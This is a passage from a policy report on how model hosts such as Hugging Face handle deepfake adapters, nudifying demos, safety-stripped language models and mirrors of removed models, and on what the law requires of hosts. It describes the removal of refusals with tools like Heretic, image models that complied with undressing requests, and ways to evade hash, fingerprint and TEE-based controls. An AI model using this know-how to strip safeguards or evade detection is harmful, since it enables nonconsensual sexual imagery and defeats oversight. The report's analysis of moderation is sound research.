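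The paper's best-known figure, that 96% of the models target women, comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux", the names of two popular image generators, in their titles. They dropped the rarely used ones and sorted the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, nearly all of them women. These models made up 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample.

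The 197 models on Hugging Face apparently broke its rules. Its policy at the time forbade content published without the consent of the people in it, and the researchers found no mention of consent on any of the model cards. Civitai's rules covered the sample pictures on a model's page, so a model with non-explicit samples could stay even if its tags suggested pornography.

Civitai did better with realistic models of minors, which it banned outright, and Hawkins and colleagues found none. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing another five to ten models a month. These figures don't include models Civitai missed, but together with the researchers' search they suggest that a host can keep a forbidden category rare by checking uploads for it.

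### The Civitai ban and the re-uploads

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies that did not want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. It gave uploaders short notice before deleting the models. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had been collecting data from the site, found that it deleted at least 50,000 models.

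Users copied the models during the notice period, before Civitai deleted them. 404 Media found a Discord group with hundreds of members who were saving the models and uploading them to Hugging Face, some with a program that transferred them in batches. By July 2025 more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching the site for an actress's name would not find them. The group had built a separate website that matched each old Civitai page to its new address. The reporter was able to trace the models because Wagner and Cetinic had kept a list of what Civitai deleted.

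The re-uploads that 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of the deleted models. The ban therefore made most of the deleted models harder to obtain, at least for a time, but some moved to Hugging Face, which has different rules. Hugging Face had revised its policy in April 2025, and 404 Media found nothing in the new version that explicitly forbade models of real people. Only those meant for sexual or deceptive use clearly broke it.

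Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after 404 Media published its report, Transformer found the models still online. One of them, available for almost five months, made sexual pictures of an actress in which she looked like a teenager. Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. The company removed some and left others online, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15.

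Hugging Face also left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open, and Transformer soon found many more similar models there. A spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify such content and asked people to report it, but she did not say whether the company searched for it on its own initiative. Staff could have checked the other files in those accounts within hours, so the difficulty of detection does little to explain why the models remained.

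The pattern was similar in July 2026, when WIRED asked Hugging Face about pages that promoted "nudifying" services, which alter photographs to make people appear naked. Some of the pages then disappeared, though WIRED could not tell whether its questions were the reason. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED that dozens of models named after real people were still on the site. Their sample pictures were suggestive rather than explicit, and he thought uploaders had learned what would attract the safety staff's attention. If he is right, enforcement has changed how people present these models more than whether they upload them.

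### The audit of hosted demos

Hugging Face runs its hosted demos on its own computers, so it could refuse a request or withhold a picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested in three ways how often this happens.

- To look for safeguards, they collected the most-liked demos for 14 kinds of task on 25 June 2026, up to 100 for each. A language model, GLM-5.2, then read the code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture.
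- To see what the demos could do, they took the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing demos and gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman with a short request to undress her. Seven complied, without any attempt to trick them.
- To measure demand, they logged requests to their own editing demos, which returned only an error message. Of the 1,081 submissions in a week, 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About one sexual request in 15 concerned a minor.

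Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the submissions. An adapter trained on an actress's face can generate new pictures of her, but an editing demo needs only one photograph, which can be of anyone. The audit could not determine how many of the people pictured were real.

The findings about safeguards and capability are fairly solid, with some limits. The nine models are the ones a visitor is likely to find first, so they don't show what the average demo can do. Reading a demo's code could miss a safeguard in the model itself or on another company's server, and GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code. The 3% of demos with a filter are only about 15 of the nearly 500 sampled, so a few errors would change the percentage noticeably. But even if several times as many had a filter, most demos would still lack one.

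The 73% figure calls for more caution. Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded no accounts, to protect users' privacy, so they can't say how many people sent the requests. Someone who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would count as a separate submission. They call the figure a lower bound because they did not advertise their demos for sexual use. That is reasonable when the comparison is with demos that are advertised that way, but a well-known photo editor that works might attract a larger share of ordinary requests.

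Bouchaud and Semenzin sent Hugging Face their findings before publication and incorporated some of its comments. In public, the company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools, but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" do both. AI Forensics recommended both measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*.

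Hugging Face is right that no single filter would be able to interpret every request on its platform, because a demo can run any program its author writes, and some send the work to other companies' servers. But many image demos use Gradio, Hugging Face's own tool for building such pages, which identifies which box holds the request and which holds the picture. A filter switched on by default in Gradio would cover those demos, although an author could try to work around it.

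The company could also test demos without reading any user's requests. On 5 August 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin announced a prototype that automatically checks whether a demo will produce nonconsensual sexual pictures. They ran it on Hugging Face and found demos that did. A host could use such a program to decide which demos need a filter.

The audit soon drew political attention. On 30 July 2026, two days after its publication, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, asks for answers by 20 August to questions including these:

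- what review an image-editing demo went through before it became public
- how many demos the company had identified as able to make such pictures, and how many it had removed
- whether it had ever tried to filter requests or outputs, and what exactly had prevented it
- how a person can report that somebody used a hosted tool to make sexual pictures of them

The second and third questions matter most for judging enforcement. Hugging Face's public log of takedown notices doesn't give the number of removals, and outsiders can't assess the claim that filtering is impossible until the company explains the obstacle. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. Hugging Face did not rewrite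 its content policy in response, and the April 2025 version still applied in October 2026.

A filter on demos would not affect downloads, but it would stop the people demos are made for, who have no suitable computer or would not bother to install a model.

### Language models that don't refuse

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of "uncensored" language models, identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and classified about two-thirds of them as lacking safeguards. The search would mostly have missed models that aren't advertised as uncensored. Because the study didn't examine all of the 700,000 or so language models that the site held in June 2024, its count doesn't show what share of them lacked safeguards.

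Lin and colleagues count any language model without adequate safeguards, which includes base models that were never trained to refuse as well as models whose safeguards were removed. The most downloaded is Mistral 7B v0.1, an ordinary base model with 20 million downloads. The top ten account for nearly half of all downloads in the group, and one of them, Zephyr, came from Hugging Face's own researchers. A host that removed every model on the list would delete some of the most widely used models in language-model research.

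The remaining models are still a concern, and the number of new ones each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models from their list. These models answered 69% of the requests without refusing, while models with safeguards answered 23%. The researchers also found 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards, with services ranging from sexual role-play to writing malicious code.

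Of the 11,598 models, 1,916 (16.5%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", which usually comes from the uploader. Under Hugging Face's guidelines, as quoted by ConductAtlas, publishers can add a "not-for-all-audiences" tag to their model card, which puts a message on the page that visitors can click through. The model card of *nfaa-test*, a test page by the Hugging Face employee lunarflu, contains only this tag. Lin and colleagues instead interpret the label as Hugging Face's finding that a model broke its content policy, which would mean that the company had overlooked the other 83.5%.

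Staff sometimes ask publishers to add the "Not for all audiences" label. For example, lunarflu proposed adding it to another publisher's page in *Add "Not for all audiences" (NFAA, similar to NSFW) tag to model*. The 16.5% figure therefore mostly measures how many publishers label their own models, with some prompting from the host. It is weak evidence about enforcement because the label doesn't record a violation or block a download.

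It is also doubtful that Hugging Face forbids safety-stripped models. Its policy bans content that harms people, but doesn't say whether that includes models that could merely help someone do harm. Lin and colleagues assume the models are forbidden and criticise the company for acting only on users' reports. Security staff have legitimate uses for models that refuse less, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July 2026 break-in. If the company wants to ban some safety-stripped models, it will first have to specify which ones.

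### Why prohibited models are hard to detect

Searching names and descriptions is the easiest way to find prohibited models, but uploaders can change both in seconds. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues sorted by hand, only about 12% of the models of real people had names that suggested sexual content. The models re-uploaded from Civitai had names that did not indicate their content.

Lin and colleagues compared a keyword search with a program that links each model in a network to the parent models and training datasets named on its page. The program starts from 1,218 language models known to lack safeguards, 1,218 known to have them, and some labelled datasets. It learns to classify each model from its own description and those of its neighbours in the network. It can still flag a model with a bland description if that model comes from an uncensored parent and a dataset of harmful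 answers.

On models with known labels, the program was right 98.9% of the time and the keyword search 74.2%. The test was easier than real moderation because Lin and colleagues took the labels from models that openly stated whether they had safeguards. The program also depends on publishers to name parent models and datasets, which someone trying to avoid detection can leave out. One of its false alarms was a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that had safeguards but whose page warned of unpredictable answers. A host that removed models on such evidence would give publishers a reason to drop honest warnings.

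A moderator can't tell from the weights what the publisher meant them to be used for. The same adapter for an actress's face can produce a film poster or a sexual deepfake.

Running every model would show more about what it can do. Lin and colleagues consider this impractical because installing each one takes at least ten minutes, or more than 13 years for 700,000 models on a single machine. Checking only new uploads would be more practical for a large host. Hugging Face gains roughly 3,000 models each day, and installing them would take 500 hours of machine time, or about $1,500 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of the tests.

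Interpreting the results would be harder. Language models with safeguards still answered nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, so any cut-off the host chose would misclassify some models. To test an image adapter, the host has to know which word makes it generate the face and then recognise whose face it is. That may work for a film star but not for a private person whose pictures the host has never seen. If a model depicts children, the test itself could produce illegal pictures.

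### Which remedies would help

Hugging Face could easily have caught the re-uploads from Civitai by matching files. Wagner and Cetinic's list includes the SHA-256 hash of each deleted model, and Hugging Face already computes this hash for large files. Comparing every upload with 50,000 known hashes would take almost no computation and would catch exact copies even under generic names. Uploaders could change the hash by saving the weights in a slightly different form. Hugging Face could then compare the weights directly, since rounding a weight from 0.1234 to 0.1250 leaves it close to the original. This takes more computation, but adapters are small. Neither comparison would find a new model of the same person.

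A host must also decide whose list to use. Civitai deleted all models of real people, including two of Vladimir Putin that people might want for satire. 404 Media later found both on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face blocked every file on Civitai's list, it would adopt Civitai's rule by default. It would be better to send matches to moderators, who could apply Hugging Face's own rule on sexual content.

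Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who uploads a model depicting people to state whether those people consented, and to provide evidence of consent before the model goes online. Some uploaders would lie, but moderators could then remove a model because its declaration was false, without having to prove what its author intended. The rule would also burden some harmless projects. A museum that publishes a model of a long-dead painter's self-portraits could not obtain consent, so the rule would need exceptions.

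Closing accounts may achieve more than deleting individual models, because a few people upload a large share of the models. On Civitai, 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", and one of them had uploaded 975. Someone who loses an account can open another, but would have to upload everything again, and file matching would make that harder.

Hiding models from search is a weaker measure than deleting them. It would do little about the Civitai re-uploads, which people already find through an outside website. It would help more with demos, since Bouchaud and Semenzin found nudifying tools by searching Hugging Face for demos tagged as unsafe for work. But hiding pages also makes them harder to find for researchers and journalists, whose reports have led to many of the known removals. A host that hides a model it believes is abusive instead of deleting it may mainly be protecting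 itself from complaints.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when determined users can get around them. They compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, kept the model on its own servers, and checked both requests and generated images. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it for sexual deepfakes of individuals. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could switch off, and its derivatives became common tools for making such deepfakes. The comparison supports filters on hosted demos, where the operator also controls the machine. It is weaker evidence for measures against downloads, because DALL-E 2's users never had the weights.

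## What happens to copies after a model is removed

On 29 August 2024 the New York company Runway deleted its Hugging Face repository for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, but two years later anyone could still download the model from the site. Hobbyists had used it as the base for many of their own models. Stanford researchers had called this lightly filtered version the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Its developers had trained it on pictures from an index that turned out to include links to suspected child sexual abuse images. A few days before the removal, a Berkeley researcher, David Evan Harris, had asked Runway why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

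### Where the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 went

Deleting the repository did not affect the copies on users' own disks. Hugging Face's software keeps downloaded models in a cache folder, and the *Hub documentation* lists other programs that use the same folder. On 30 August, dn6, a developer of Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, explained that people with Runway's repository in their cache could keep using it. Other users could get an error even if they had weights from somewhere else, because the library looked up the model's configuration at Runway's address. As a stopgap, dn6 suggested taking the configuration from DreamShaper, a derivative of the deleted model.

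By 7 September, an account with a single member had posted a replacement under the name stable-diffusion-v1-5. In November 2025, the account's Hugging Face page, *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million next to the model, where the site normally gives monthly downloads. Much of that traffic probably came from programs, since their developers only had to change one line to use the new address. A Hugging Face employee, hysts, made this change to a demo in *Change model repo id*.

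Other users made copies to preserve the model. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file that is "hash-identical" to Runway's and another with 16-bit weights. *v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors* offers one file from the main mirror, with its SHA-256 hash, for people who don't want to download the whole repository. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is a copy of Comfy-Org's archive. On another company's site, Replicate's *stable-diffusion with v1-5 checkpoint* still offered paid runs of the model in January 2026 and listed the deleted repository as its source.

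| Copy | Would a search for Runway's exact hash find it? | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Files in users' caches | No, because the host can't search private disks | Unknown |
| Main mirror | Yes | Apparently 2.36 million downloads a month in November 2025 |
| Comfy-Org, original file | Yes | Unknown |
| Comfy-Org, 16-bit file | No, because the conversion changed the bytes | Unknown |
| Single-file copy | Yes | 7 downloads a month in August 2026 |
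| ZXC172's copy of the archive | Yes for the original file, no for the 16-bit one | 3 downloads a month in July 2026 |
| Replicate's paid service | No, because it offers results instead of files | Unknown |

The people who republished the weights didn't need Runway's permission. The model's OpenRAIL licence grants an irrevocable right to copy and republish them, even after Runway stops distributing the model, as long as the list of forbidden uses goes with them.

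Hugging Face could have removed the mirrors and chose not to. It had also been cautious about removing the original repository. When Stability AI asked it in 2022 to take down Runway's upload as a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property, the staff marked the repository as disputed and waited for a formal request. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that Stability AI then withdrew its complaint. The mirrors therefore show how little a developer achieves by withdrawing a model alone, but not what would happen if the host also looked for copies and deleted them.

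### How npm and PyPI withdraw code

Code registries have more experience with withdrawal, mostly because authors have removed packages that other people needed. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the package name "kik" and deleted 273 packages from npm. One of them, left-pad, only added characters to the start of a text until it reached a given length. But thousands of projects depended on it, directly or through other packages, and soon hundreds of npm installations were failing every minute.

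Another programmer published an equivalent package within ten minutes, as version 1.0.0. Many installations still failed because some packages required version 0.0.3. The company restored that version from a backup, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours.

Npm then limited authors' power to delete. Under its current policy, an author can remove a package within 72 hours of publication if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one owner. If a package doesn't meet the conditions, its author can "deprecate" it, which leaves it available but shows a warning to anyone who downloads it.

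PyPI lets authors "yank" a release. If an author yanks version 2.1 of a package because of a security flaw, a user who asks for any version from 2.0 upwards gets 2.0 or 2.2 instead. A user whose project requires exactly 2.1 still gets it, and the installer should display a warning with the author's reason, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking*. The rule protects new users from a bad release without breaking old projects. PyPI's *Yanking* recommends the practice for releases that are broken, incompatible or insecure.

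Package authors can also still delete a PyPI release outright. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed to forbid this after 72 hours, except for test versions. It described harm from earlier deletions. In 2022, for instance, the maintainer of the atomicwrites package deleted it to get rid of its "critical" label, which broke the widely used testing tool pytest. Nine of the 13 registries compared in the proposal already restricted deletion by authors. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because they had concluded that Python's procedure for technical standards might not be the right place to change PyPI's policy.

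### What differs when the withdrawn files are weights

Copies of code also remain after the original is deleted. According to npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, several thousand mirrors copy each new public package within two or three seconds. When an author deletes a package, npm tells the mirrors but can't make them delete their copies. npm calls a removal after the first day "entirely a cosmetic change" and advises authors who have published a password to change it.

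| | npm package | PyPI release | Weights on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the author delete it at will? | Only if it is new or little used | Yes | Yes |
| What is the milder alternative? | A warning at each download | Installers pick another version unless the user named this one | A notice on the model's page |
| Do existing copies keep working? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Copies of both code and weights remain on other people's machines after removal. The two differ in whether a warning can reach people who have copies and whether those people have a reason to act on it.

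A package installer contacts the registry, or a mirror, each time somebody sets up a project on a new machine, so a warning can be delivered then. Under PyPI's rules, a mirror that carries a yanked file must mark it as yanked. Alert services can also warn projects that have already installed the package. A quantised copy of a model on another account has no such connection to the original page, so people who download the copy won't see a notice the original developer adds there.

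Users of a faulty software package usually want the better version, but someone who uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make sexual pictures does not want a safer replacement. That person learns from a warning only that the file may soon be harder to find.

Deletion also left Runway's ordinary users without an explanation. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the user aki0327 saw an error page, assumed there was a problem with the licence agreement and asked for access. Someone replied with the address of the mirror. A page that explained the removal and suggested an alternative would have influenced that user's choice more.

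Hugging Face could adopt something like yanking for faulty models. Its library would block downloads of a withdrawn version by name, show the reason, and still supply the version to anyone who gave the exact commit hash. That would be a poor response to a model built for abuse, since people would soon share the hash. Npm and PyPI also treat malicious packages differently from faulty ones. Their administrators can delete malware even where authors can't delete their own packages.

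The usual tests for deletion also work against safety here. OpenSSF's *package deletion policies* suggests letting authors delete a package only if it has fewer than a set number of downloads, since removing a popular one disrupts more people. But each additional download of a dangerous model is another reason to remove it. A host therefore has to weigh the disruption caused by removal against the harm it prevents, instead of relying on a download limit.

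### Models that stop on a fixed date

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can end all use of it on an announced date, after which every request fails. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for generally available models.

Customers often replace a retired model only after it has been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved projects away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and found 3,933 that concerned models already shut down. Many of the matches turned out to be something else, so two people checked a sample. After correcting for these errors, Kim estimates that 82% of the real changes came after the shutdown date.

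Some of those projects may not have been in active use. The checkers classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a working product, and the data don't include projects whose developers gave up. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, only 13% of the changes came late. Leaving the API required more rewriting than changing a model name, which may also have made people plan ahead.

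The provider can undo a shutdown as well, because it still has the weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve those of its retired models.

### How many copies safety-stripped models have

Runway's model was unusually famous, so its mirrors don't show how many copies a typical model has. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives figures for language models with their safeguards removed. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese. It also reviewed everything published by 15 accounts already known for such models. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into categories.

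| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-stripped models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies, mostly quantised | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Irrelevant search results | 5,367 |

Each original had about 2.4 repackaged copies on average. The account huihui-ai had published 192 originals, and other accounts had made roughly 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine per original. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to 1.9.

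These numbers are less reliable than they look, because GPT-5 classified each repository only once and nobody compared its answers with a human's or estimated its error rate. The search would also miss a model with an innocuous name, including a renamed copy of a model the company found.

Several repositories can also hold versions of the same model. *Code*, Triangle104's list of its quantised programming models, includes six repositories for one Qwen model, each compressed to a different level. If the account treated safety-stripped models the same way, its 936 repositories in the study would contain only about 156 different models.

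10a Labs concludes that the copies make these models persist "regardless of upstream removal". But it counted copies at one point in time and didn't track what happened to them after an original was removed. The average number of copies per original also doesn't show how many originals had none, and a host could remove each of those from its site completely by deleting one repository.

### Removing copies one at a time or by account

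Even so, simple arithmetic supports much of the conclusion. Assume that a host finds and removes each public copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then removes all *n* copies with probability 0.9^*n*, so at least one survives with probability 1 − 0.9^*n*.

| Public copies | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 73 | 99.95% |

Three copies is a little above the average in the study, and ten is close to the average for huihui-ai. The last row is a real case, in which the AI service Venice.ai commissioned a safety-stripped version of a Mistral model and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of it.

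But removals aren't independent, because many copies belong to the same few accounts. If ten copies are held by two accounts and the host closes each account with a probability of 0.9, the chance that any copy survives is 19%, compared with 65% in the table. Three accounts made just over half of the copies that 10a Labs found: mradermacher with 2,905, Triangle104 with 936 and RichardErkhov with 364. Closing these accounts would leave 3,959 copies, or 1.1 per original.

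If a host banned safety-stripped models, closing those three accounts would also remove a great deal of legitimate work. RichardErkhov has repackaged more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so it would make more sense to delete the 364 safety-stripped ones and warn the owner.

The gain might not last, because redistributors are easy to replace. Anyone can quantise an original again in minutes while it remains online, and mradermacher already does so on request. Many originals are easy to replace too. Heretic, a program that appeared on GitHub in late 2025, removes a model's refusals with a single command. The number of originals published each month rose from about 89 before Heretic's release to about 338 afterwards. To keep a safety-stripped version of a popular model off its site, a host would have to keep checking new uploads.

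A model is certain to survive removal from Hugging Face if there is a copy on another site that never removes such models. 10a Labs searched only Hugging Face, so it can't say how many originals have copies on ModelScope or on private servers.

One of the three accounts, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after the study's data collection. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. It claims that copies of the account's 936 repositories remain elsewhere, but it gives no count of them and describes no search. The claim is plausible because redistributors often package the same originals. Nobody appears to have published a check of which files returned, under what names, or how many people still download them. Someone with the study's list of repositories could do this in a few days, and the results would be better evidence about account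 closures than any calculation.

### What removal still achieves

Removing a model can't stop someone who already has the file or is willing to look for it elsewhere. Meta's takedown notices over the leaked LLaMA weights failed for this reason. But most people take whatever is easiest to find, and a host has considerable influence over that.

Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 differ greatly in how often they are downloaded. The main mirror apparently had more than two million downloads a month, while two others had fewer than ten. If Hugging Face removed the main mirror, some users would find another copy, but programs that load the model from that mirror automatically would fail until someone edited them. Some of those programs have no active maintainer and would never load the model again. Counting the copies still online would not measure this disruption.

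Default settings also affect which models developers use. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend models stripped of their safeguards, and GPT-5 classed a quarter of them as openly malicious. Installation instructions mentioned Ollama for 43% of the applications and a direct download from Hugging Face for 14%. Models from the Dolphin family powered 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Ollama's library, where a developer can install Dolphin with one command.

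The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured and several months before Heretic increased the supply of models. That fits the idea that convenience matters more than supply, though many other things about AI changed in 2025. If the idea is right, Ollama could reduce the use of a model more by dropping it from its library than Hugging Face could by deleting dozens of obscure copies. Developers who specifically wanted the model could still load it from a file.

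Removal seems to work best for models that few people have copied and that are hard to recreate, and worst for famous base models with open licences, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Users acting together can also partly undo a removal. 404 Media found more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face that Civitai had banned. Some users now prepare for deletions. todie's *model-bank* keeps tested models in a personal mirror to protect against "upstream repo mutation/deletion" and records each file's hash.

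### Weights that a developer could switch off

Several proposals would let developers withdraw weights after people have downloaded them. Each has to be in place before a model is first released, so none would work on the millions of models already in circulation.

The simplest way to make published weights revocable is to encrypt them. The program that runs the model fetches the key from the developer's server each time it starts, and the developer revokes the model by no longer providing the key. This works only if users can never access the decrypted weights. On an ordinary computer they can, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and its owner can copy them from memory. If one person publishes that copy, anyone who downloads it can run the model without the key.

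Users can also get around an expiry date. A program can block a model from running after 31 December, but the user can set back the clock or use another program. A developer could try to train the date into the model, as Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave differently when the prompt gave the year as 2024. However, the model would get the date only from its input, so a user could enter a false one. The user could also fine-tune the model until the date no longer affected its behavior.

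Hardware checks are more promising. Some data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H100, can run programs in a protected mode that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading the memory. With such chips, revocable weights could work like this:

1. The chip produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the chip and the software running on it.
2. The developer's server checks the report and sends a key that is valid for, say, 30 days.
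3. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model there.
4. After 30 days the approved software deletes the key and asks for another. If the developer has revoked the model, the server refuses.

Cloud companies already sell this protected mode to customers who want to keep their data private, so the basic technology works. But its designers mostly had in mind customers who rent a machine, while a person who downloads weights owns the machine and can take it apart. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that relies on physical access to the machine. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys, and used them to get around Nvidia's protection as well. No large developer is known to have released a general-purpose language model whose weights it can revoke this way.

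The method would also remove much of what makes open weights useful. Most home computers lack the necessary chips. Users couldn't inspect the weights for backdoors, and they could fine-tune or quantise the model only if the approved software allowed it. A hospital that relied on the model would have to trust the developer to keep issuing keys, as it would with a hosted service. The method could still be a reasonable compromise for a developer that wouldn't otherwise publish its weights, because customers could keep their data on their own computers.

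*OML: Open, Monetizable, and Loyal AI* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format in which anyone could download a model but would need the owner's permission for each use. It considers enforcing this with secure hardware, encryption or deliberately scrambled programs. The first version instead relies on fingerprints, which let the owner catch violations and penalise them afterwards but do not block unauthorised use.

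### Tracing copies by fingerprint

A fingerprint is a property of a model that remains when its file is changed. A hash matches only exact copies, but a fingerprint could let a host recognise a quantised or fine-tuned copy under a new name.

Some fingerprints are secret inputs that a model is trained to answer in a particular way. The owner can check a suspicious model by sending it the input, even if the model runs behind somebody else's API. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu et al., 2024) tested this method on 11 language models and found that they usually still gave the answer after the light kinds of fine-tuning that most hobbyists use. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong et al., 2024) found that such fingerprints could also survive merging, while a watermark stored in the rounding of the weights could not.

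The method depends on nobody else discovering the phrase. The phrase triggers a backdoor with a harmless response, so a redistributor could look for the backdoor with the same scanners that hosts might use against attackers, and then train it away. The owner must also plant the backdoor before releasing the model.

Other fingerprints come from the weights themselves and need no preparation. *HuRef* (Zeng et al., 2024) treats a model's weights as one long list of numbers that defines a direction. Fine-tuning moves each number only slightly, so the direction hardly changes. For example, fine-tuning might change a model with only three weights from 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 to 0.52, −0.19 and 0.11. The cosine similarity between these two lists is 0.999, where 1 means identical directions and unrelated long lists score close to 0.

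A redistributor could hide a copy's resemblance to the original by reordering the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers the same. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate quantities that stay the same under the kinds of reordering they considered. When they trained a model to move its weights away from their original direction, its performance suffered, which suggests that a copy can't easily escape detection and remain useful. A disguise that the researchers didn't consider might still work.

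For a host, the larger problem is that this kind of fingerprint identifies only the model's family. It can show that an upload descends from Llama 3.1, but thousands of permitted models do too. To recognise one banned derivative, the host would have to subtract the base model's weights from both the upload and the banned model, then compare the differences. Removing a model's refusals may change its weights very little, and the rounding errors in a 4-bit copy can be as large as the changes the host is looking for. A match would therefore be a reason for a moderator to test the model, but weak grounds for deleting it automatically.

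Fingerprinting also requires access to the suspected copy. A host can check the models uploaded to it, and an owner can query a model offered as a public service, but neither can examine a model on someone else's private computer. Even an authority with the power to order a recall would first have to find out who holds the copies.

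## What the law requires of developers and hosts

Most of the law that applies to model repositories predates them. Lawmakers wrote copyright and platform rules for songs, videos and posts, and product rules for goods that a manufacturer can recall. The European Union's AI Act and a few American state laws cover developers of AI models, but they contain little about the sites that host the weights.

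### When a host is liable for an uploaded model

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a host from paying damages when its users infringe copyright. To qualify, the host must register an agent who receives complaints and must close the accounts of repeat infringers. A complaint then goes through these steps:

1. The copyright owner sends a signed notice that identifies the work, the infringing material and its location.
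2. The host promptly removes the material and tells the uploader.
3. If the uploader objects in a counter-notice, the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

A host that ignores a valid notice loses the protection, but the owner must still prove the infringement.

These steps work well for a pirated film, because anyone can compare the upload with the original. If a novelist complains about a language model, however, the host must decide whether a file of numbers is a copy of the novel. Two European courts answered similar questions differently in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. A week later, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models reproduced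 them almost word for word in response to simple prompts. Both were first-instance rulings that a higher court could change, and neither case involved a host. Still, the rulings suggest that a complainant should send the host a prompt and the resulting text along with the repository's address.

American hosts rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act against most complaints outside copyright. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, with exceptions that include federal crimes. Weights that a user uploads seem to fit that description, but a picture from a hosted demo fits less well because the host's computer generated it. No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a model host from complaints about such pictures.

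The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers every kind of illegal content. A host is not liable for content it doesn't know to be illegal, if it acts promptly once it knows. It must offer an electronic form for notices of illegal content and give uploaders reasons for its decisions. A notice establishes knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

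The DSA relies on other laws to define what is illegal, which limits its use against models. If someone reports an adapter that imitates an actress's face, and the model's page shows pornographic pictures of her, the host can judge the pictures at once. The adapter is harder to judge because, until recently, no EU-wide law made such a tool illegal in itself. Gorwa and Veale concluded in January 2024 that neither platform law nor AI law adequately covered model hosts. The EU has since banned some tools for making sexual images, so a notice about one of those tools can now cite the ban.

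### What the EU requires of developers who publish weights

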